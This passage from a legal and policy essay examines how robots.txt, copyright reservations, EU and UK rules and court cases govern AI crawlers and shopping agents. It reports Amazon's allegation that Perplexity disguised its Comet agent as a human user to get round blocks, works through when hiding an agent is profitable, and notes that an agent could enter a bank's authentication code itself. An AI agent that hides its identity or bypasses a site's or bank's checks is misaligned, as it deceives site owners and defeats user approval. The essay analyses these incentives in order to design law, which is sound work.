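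*Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007) fits less well. Goldman says the facts are still unclear, but as he understands them, RMG supplied software that ticket brokers used to grab scarce tickets. It also relayed the brokers' requests through many IP addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories.

| | Who gave the task | What the software's maker contributed | Result for the maker |
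|---|---|---|---|
| *Ticketmaster v. RMG* | Ticket brokers | The software, and addresses that reduced blocking | Lost on several theories |
| *Facebook v. Power Ventures* | Facebook users | Its own systems, which caused messages to go out on Facebook | Lost under the CFAA |
| *Meta v. BrandTotal* | Users who installed an extension | Software that collected data already on their computers | No access through the extension |
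| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | Comet users | The software, and instructions for each step | Injunction vacated |

Goldman asks whether Ticketmaster should have been limited to suing the brokers if only the user acts, or whether its victory suggests that Amazon should win against Perplexity under some other law. The second possibility is consistent with the Ninth Circuit's opinion, which left other claims open. RMG's relays also suggest how a court might distinguish between toolmakers. A maker that supplies a general tool has a better defense than one that keeps helping its customers get around blocks. Amazon alleges that Perplexity disguised Comet as a human user to get around blocks.

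Goldman worries that nobody can tell in advance when an operator will be liable. Courts will have to examine what each operator does to help its users, which he expects to produce inconsistent results and high legal costs. A small operator may not be able to afford the case even if it would eventually win.

Goldman is also uneasy about using terms of service to settle the dispute. If every site writes its own rules about agents, people could become legally liable during ordinary errands because they didn't check whether each site allowed their software. But Amazon had stated its preference clearly, and he sees a case for the law to support a preference that clear. Site owners need some power to keep out hostile traffic, though in his experience they claim more than they should. A permission manifest could reduce users' risk of liability, since the agent could check each site's rules for them,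 but it wouldn't show which rules a court should enforce.

### A reason to stay anonymous

The ruling weakens the incentive to identify an agent honestly. Amazon wanted a user-agent string so that it could block the Assistant, and Perplexity would probably have lost access by sending one. An operator that doesn't identify its agent keeps access until the site recognizes the agent, and now faces less risk of liability under the CFAA if the agent runs on users' computers.

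In the earlier inequality, with a gain of 10 and a loss of 100, hiding an agent is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 10%. If 60 of that 100 came from the risk of a computer-access lawsuit, and the ruling removes that risk, the possible loss falls to 40 and hiding is worthwhile as long as the chance of detection is below 25%. These numbers are invented, but any operator that took the CFAA seriously before August now faces a smaller possible loss.

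The decision may also influence how companies build agents. Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, sees a powerful incentive to run them through users' browsers and devices, and Wilson Sonsini advises operators to avoid direct connections between their servers and the sites their tools visit. Shops have the most trouble recognizing agents that run this way, so moving an agent from the cloud to the customer's computer to reduce legal risk would also make it harder to identify.

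An operator still takes risks if its agent doesn't identify itself. Amazon says Muse doesn't, yet it blocked the agent, so a large retailer can recognize at least some hidden agents. An operator that wants commercial agreements with shops has a reason to be open with them, and a record of disguising its agent could hurt it in a tort or unfair-competition case. A small shop can't count on these deterrents, because it probably lacks Amazon's detection systems and few operators need an agreement with it.

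The shop's terms could require customers to use only agents that identify themselves. This would bind customers to a rule about the user-agent string, which the operator controls and most customers have never heard of.

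## Where statutes give signals force, and where they do not reach agents

Under a 2019 European Union statute, whether copying for AI training is lawful depends on the site owner's signal, so an owner who objects doesn't have to rely on trespass or contract law. Article 4 of the Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market permits copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital text and data to find information such as patterns. Under Article 4(3), the permission doesn't apply if the owner has "expressly reserved" this use in an appropriate manner, such as by "machine-readable means" for content published online.

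Suppose shop.example is a German shop that owns the copyright in its lamp photographs. A company may copy the photographs to mine them unless the shop publishes a valid reservation, in which case the copying infringes its copyright unless the company has a license or another exception applies. The server still sends the photographs to any crawler that requests them, so the statute changes only what the shop can do afterwards. American judges disagreed about whether an owner's silence amounts to permission, but the directive settles the question for mining.

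A reservation has no effect on research organizations and cultural heritage institutions that mine works for scientific research, because Article 3 gives them a separate exception. The privacy association IAPP notes in *The EU AI Act and copyrights compliance* that legislators wrote these rules before generative AI became common and may not have fully anticipated it. Paul Keller, who co-edits the IETF's AI preference vocabulary, writes in Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) that EU courts have nevertheless consistently treated AI training as a form of text and data mining.

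### What counts as machine-readable

The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, an association that publishes a free dataset of links to images, each with a description. LAION had downloaded one of his photographs from a picture agency's website to check whether the description matched the image. The agency's terms reserved its rights in ordinary prose. A Hamburg court dismissed the claim in September 2024 because it considered the copying to be scientific research. The court also suggested that this wording might count as machine-readable, since large language models can process it.

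The appeals court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on December 10, 2025, but took a stricter view of the reservation written in prose. It held that software must be able to interpret a reservation so that, in Open Future's translation, "in an automated process, the content covered by the reservation is not processed". The agency's terms failed this test under the technology of late 2021. LAION would have won even if the reservation had been valid, because the court also accepted the research exception. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* lists the case as pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

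The ruling did help photographers who market their pictures through an agency. The court's press release, Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), explains that the agency's reservation counts as the photographer's own. Web platforms might argue that the opt-outs they write into customers' robots.txt files also count as the customers' own. That argument is weaker, because a customer who has never opened the settings page hasn't obviously "expressly reserved" anything.

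Other courts have set different thresholds. In *DPG Media v. HowardsHome* (2024), the Amsterdam District Court held that Article 4(3) doesn't require a particular technical standard, but that automated systems must be able to detect and process the reservation in practice. In October 2025, a Danish court accepted a ban on scraping or data mining that appeared in a policy published as an ordinary web page. Neither case was about AI training.

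If the lamp shop's only reservation is a sentence in its terms of service, that sentence would probably count under the Danish ruling, but it would have failed in Hamburg for copying in 2021. It might pass the Hamburg test for copying today, because the test depends on what software could do at the time of copying. The ScrapeBench results suggest that software can now often act on prose when given the text, but much less reliably when it has to find the text first. LAION had argued that software must be able to find and classify a reservation without any risk of misinterpretation, a standard that almost no prose could meet.

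More than half of the sites that Cui and colleagues found with written bans on AI training did not fully disallow GPTBot in robots.txt. Their owners would depend at least partly on courts accepting bans written in prose.

A robots.txt rule easily meets the requirement that software can act on it, but its meaning is less certain. The Hamburg court also objected that the agency's terms didn't mention text and data mining, so software would have had to work out whether they covered it. A plain "Disallow: /" doesn't mention mining either. The training token that four large companies backed in October 2026 names its purpose, so it would probably be a clearer reservation.

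### A regulator behind the reservation

An owner who sues under copyright law has to show that a company copied particular works, which is hard because server logs don't show what happens to a page after a crawler collects it. The EU's AI Act offers a second way to enforce reservations. CEPIC's *European Commission launches stakeholder consultation on AI Act opt-out protocols* explains that Article 53(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose AI models to identify and comply with reservations made under Article 4(3). Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce this duty by demanding documents, evaluating models and imposing fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

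In the earlier inequality, G < p × L, the fine increases L, the operator's loss if someone detects a breach. The Act does less to increase p, the chance of detection. Providers have to publish a summary of their training content. But under the Commission's template, large providers have to name only the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content, so a small lamp shop would probably not appear.

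The Act doesn't specify which signals count, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, partly does. Its signatories commit to using crawlers that follow robots.txt, as defined in RFC 9309, and to respecting certain other machine-readable protocols. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance another way.

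This commitment covers crawlers that gather training data, but not fetchers that open a page to answer someone's question or agents that make purchases. OpenAI therefore wouldn't obviously breach the code by withdrawing its promise that ChatGPT-User would obey robots.txt.

The Commission is also trying to agree on a list of other signals that providers must respect. It opened a consultation in December 2025, based on the EU intellectual property office's study of existing methods. CADE Project's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act* reports that the Commission expects signatories and other providers to respect the protocols on the list, and that it will review the list at least every two years.

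The list appears to have been undecided in September 2026, when *Copyright & AI* (Wham, 2026), a post on a technology industry blog, warned against making providers follow "flawed opt-outs" and argued for international standards instead. In October, Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) objected that there was still no agreed standard and that companies didn't respect existing tools such as robots.txt. Groups that otherwise disagree support standardization. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief financed by Meta, argues that opt-outs sacrifice some of the economic benefits of unrestricted mining, but also that they can't work without standardized, machine-readable reservations.

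Even a good standard for websites wouldn't protect copies of a work on other sites. If a blogger reposts a shop's photograph, the shop's robots.txt doesn't apply to the blogger's site. Creative Commons proposes an EU registry of opt-outs, and the European Commission has ordered a feasibility study. According to Pinsent Masons, the study found that opt-outs could be more effective with technology that recognizes content after people share, reformat or rename it. A registry that used this technology could protect a photograph wherever a crawler finds it, but someone would have to run the registry and settle ownership disputes.

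### Google's crawler and Meta's terms

Some owners have a legal right to refuse but would lose too much by using it. Google used the same crawler to collect pages for ordinary search and for AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results. The European Publishers Council told Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that blocking this crawler would be "self-defeating", because a publisher would also lose visitors from search. Google faced no comparable loss, much as it could ignore ACAP without losing publishers it needed.

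The CMA changed those incentives on June 3, 2026, using its powers over companies with "strategic market status". Its *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to let publishers withhold pages collected for search from the training of its generative AI and from grounding, which means consulting web content to produce an answer. Google may not downrank publishers that use these controls or get around their choice by acquiring the same content from another source. A "publisher" is anyone who makes content available on the web, including the lamp shop.

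The CMA gave Google until December 3, 2026 to comply, and three more months to offer page-level controls over grounding in search. Those controls would let the shop keep its reviews out of AI Overviews while leaving its lamp pages in. The requirement covers answers shown to people in the United Kingdom, but Google plans to offer the controls worldwide, according to *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026).

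The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) still lets Google use open-source datasets, even if they contain pages whose owners have opted out. Google also doesn't have to remove content it added to a model before the owner opted out.

The CMA considered making Google use separate crawlers for search and AI, which several publishers wanted because it would make compliance easier to monitor. A site could then refuse the AI crawler by name and check its own log for visits. The CMA rejected this as too costly, because a second crawl of the whole web would impose small costs on a huge number of sites. A publisher that opts out must therefore trust Google's controls, which the CMA will check partly through Google's compliance reports. The CMA thinks the two approaches are about equally hard to monitor. That may be true for a regulator that can demand internal records, but a site owner would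 find separate crawlers much easier to check.

Recent rulings against Meta raise a related problem, although they aren't about robots.txt. Media groups said Meta's new business terms would have forced them to hand over content for AI to keep using its platforms. On that reading, a publisher could have reserved its rights on its own website but given them away by keeping its Facebook page. Meta replied that the terms concerned advertising and business products, not news scraping, according to EconoTimes' *Norwegian Publishers Ask Court to Pause Meta Terms Over AI Concerns* (2026). The Norwegian Media Businesses' Association's *Norwegian Media Companies Prevail in Court Against Meta* (2026) reports that the Oslo District Court ruled in favor of the media companies on October 28, 2026.

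A week later, a São Paulo judge ordered Meta to stop collecting training content from members of three Brazilian press associations, with a fine of one million reais for each day it failed to comply. The Straits Times' *Court orders Meta to halt training on Brazilian media content* (2026) reports that he suspended the disputed terms as an abuse of rights. The order is preliminary, and he issued it before hearing from Meta.

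### From copying to clicking

The rules described so far concern what companies do with copied content. An agent that buys a lamp may copy almost nothing, and other laws govern the rest of what it does.

| What the agent or its operator does | Law that may apply | Effect of the site's signal |
|---|---|---|
| Copies photographs for training | EU copyright law and the AI Act | A valid reservation ends the permission to mine |
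| Uses a news article to answer a question | EU press publishers' right | Still before the Court of Justice |
| Buys one lamp | Contract, consumer and payment law | At most, evidence of the shop's terms |
| Gets around a ticket seller's purchase limit | US Better Online Ticket Sales Act | The posted limit matters if a technical measure enforces it |
| Sends advertising to strangers | Anti-spam and data protection law | Usually none |

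The press publishers' right in the second row is at issue in *Like Company v Google*, the first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice. A Hungarian publisher objects to Google's Gemini chatbot using its articles in answers. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on November 3 by one of the court's advisers, treats retrieving an article for an answer as an online use of a press publication, and training as something different. Szpunar also wrote that intellectual property law can address only "a small fraction" of AI's implications. The opinion doesn't bind the court, and a lamp shop wouldn't hold the press publishers' right because it isn't a press publisher. But the distinction between retrieval and training matters for user-triggered fetchers, because a reservation against training may not settle what they can do.

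Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. A customer whose assistant orders the wrong lamp may therefore have to pay for it. In the EU, consumers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, but this right doesn't cover hotel bookings or event tickets for a particular date, which are obvious tasks for an agent.

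European payment law comes closest to the permission manifest's rule that an agent must ask its user before buying. Banks must generally authenticate the payer with two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and for online payments the approval must be tied to the amount and the recipient. The shop doesn't have to trust the agent's claim that its user agreed, because the bank asks the user. Exemptions cover some payments up to €30 and some that the payment provider considers low risk. The check would fail if the agent could read the bank's code in its user's messages and enter it.

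Two newer laws deal with responsibility for AI more directly, though neither requires an operator to read a site's signals. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold after December 9, 2026, treat software as a product. They cover injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not money spent on an unwanted purchase.

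Data protection law recognizes signals from people rather than sites. In the EU, the GDPR lets people object by automated means to some uses of their data, and California requires businesses to honor Global Privacy Control. If an agent collects strangers' details from a website, its operator may have duties to those strangers whatever the site's robots.txt allows. The GDPR may become more permissive. In October 2026, EU member states backed an amendment that noyb's *AI* (2026) describes as "creating massive loopholes for AI".

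Disclosure rules don't cover the shop either. The AI Act requires developers to ensure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system. This applies to a person who chats with the assistant, but not to the lamp shop's server, because it isn't a person. In its decision, the CMA mentions agents only to note that Google is adding them to search and that the regulator will monitor the changes.

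### Four conditions that call for law

A convention can work when an operator has its own reasons to follow it. It is not enough on its own if any of four conditions holds, and each condition calls for a different legal instrument.

| Condition | Legal instrument | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can identify the agent | A duty on commercial operators to identify their agents | Less anonymity, and easier exclusion of rivals |
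| Breaking the rule pays | Fines and investigations | Public money, and excessive caution by operators |
| The harm falls on third parties | Rules against the harmful act itself | A separate law for each kind of harm |
| The act cannot be undone | Approval beforehand, or a right to cancel | Interruptions for users, and returns for shops |

When an agent can't be identified, p is close to zero, so even a huge penalty has little effect. A statute could require companies that offer agents to the public to sign their agents' requests, and could punish companies that disguise an agent as an ordinary browser. That would remove the advantage that *Amazon v. Perplexity* gave to hidden agents. But it would also make it easier for large retailers to exclude competing assistants, as Amazon wanted to do. Legislators could pair the statute with a rule against unfair exclusion by dominant platforms, similar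 to the CMA's rule that Google may not punish publishers for opting out. Neither rule would have much effect on someone running a modified agent at home.

When breaking the rule pays, taking away the profit isn't a sufficient deterrent. Suppose an operator gains G from a violation, and a regulator that detects it with probability p confiscates the gain and adds a fine F. The operator keeps the gain with probability 1 − p, so the violation stops being profitable only if

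F > G × (1 − p) / p

If a violation yields a gain of 20 and has a 5% chance of detection, the fine has to exceed 380 to deter it. If better investigations raise the chance of detection to 20%, a fine above 80 is enough. Regulators may therefore get more from auditors and test accounts than from a higher maximum fine. Heavy fines can also make operators too cautious, so that agents refuse purchases that shops would welcome. Large companies can pay lawyers to work out the limits, while small ones may avoid the market.

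Harm to third parties is a different problem because the shop and the agent's user may both be satisfied. If a shop sells forty lamps to a reseller's agent, the shop gets paid, but customers who then find the lamps sold out have no say in the shop's permission manifest. An agent that sends advertising through a site's contact forms may also serve its user well while annoying others.

The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 forbids getting around a technical measure that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits. It is a useful model for agents because it gives a site's stated rule legal force against one kind of conduct without making every rule on the site binding. But the Federal Trade Commission did not bring its first cases until January 2021, more than four years after the Act became law.

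Finally, a later penalty cannot undo some harms. The São Paulo judge accepted that the damage to the media outlets would be "irreversible" once Meta had trained its models on their content, so he acted before the new terms took effect. A regulator could order a company to delete a trained model, but that would also destroy whatever the company had built lawfully with it. For purchases, the law can require approval beforehand, as European payment rules do, or give buyers a right to cancel. Requiring approval makes agents less convenient for users, while a right to cancel leaves shops to pay for processing returns. Neither helps when an agent has sent a private document to the wrong person, so only a restriction on what the agent can send would prevent that harm.

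### The case against binding signals

Brewster Kahle, the founder of the Internet Archive, has dealt with robots.txt since the 1990s and thinks making it law would be a serious mistake. In *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law* (Kahle, 2025), a message to an IETF mailing list, he argued that the files often don't reflect what a site's owner wants. A technician may add a rule to fix a temporary problem and never remove it. One such rule kept robots away from public-domain material on the Library of Congress website. The rule contradicted the library's policy, but a deputy librarian tried and failed to get it removed.

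European copyright law would not have made that rule binding, because nobody needs a copyright exception to copy public-domain works. Kahle's example is a much stronger argument against a general duty to obey robots.txt, because such a duty would have turned a forgotten technical fix into a legal prohibition. Owners' mistakes are another reason for caution. If an owner tried to block crawlers with an invalid line, a court would have to decide whether a crawler should follow what the owner wrote or what the owner meant.

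Kahle also objected that robots.txt gives platforms inappropriate power over material their users have posted. The Hamburg court's view that an agency's reservation counts as the photographer's own could increase that power. Kahle preferred to leave AI out of the standard and let anyone use such signals voluntarily. The code of practice makes this concern more pressing because its robots.txt commitment extends to later versions of the protocol that meet certain conditions. Engineers who revise the standard may therefore change what companies have to do in Europe without a legislature voting on their text.

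In a June 2026 essay for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), republished by Techdirt, EFF lawyer Tori Noble warned that preference signals could become legally binding in some countries, and that Web Bot Auth could let sites admit only bots on an approved list. Sites could then charge for access, which large AI companies could afford but researchers, archivists and startups often could not. Noble argued that these proposals would let site owners block journalism, accessibility tools and research that holds governments to account. She accepted that AI bots can overload websites, and supported the part of Web Bot Auth's work that tries to prevent this.

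Owners can't override Europe's research exception with a reservation or a contract. It also let LAION, a non-commercial association, win in court even though companies could use its dataset too. But the exception protects research organizations and cultural heritage institutions, so a journalist or a startup may get no help from it. Creative Commons says the exception's uncertain scope already harms public-interest research, and wants the EU to broaden it. Creative Commons also supports better identification of bots, as long as privacy and public-interest uses are protected.

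One reply to the worry about entrenching large firms is that a law can target the largest companies. Britain's requirement applies only to Google. In its response to the CMA, one group complained that this created two tiers of obligation, with other AI developers subject only to ordinary copyright law. Leaving signals voluntary doesn't guarantee an open web either. Cloudflare already decides by default which bots can reach many sites, and Open Future warns that without shared, openly governed standards, private intermediaries could make it normal to pay for each crawl or click.

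The EFF's objections are most persuasive against laws that would let a site decide which software may read its public pages. They are much less persuasive against laws about particular acts, such as evading a purchase limit or sending spam. An archive doesn't need to place orders to preserve a page, and a blind customer's AI assistant could still read every product description if the law required the customer's approval before payment. The law would have to allow forms of approval that the customer can use.
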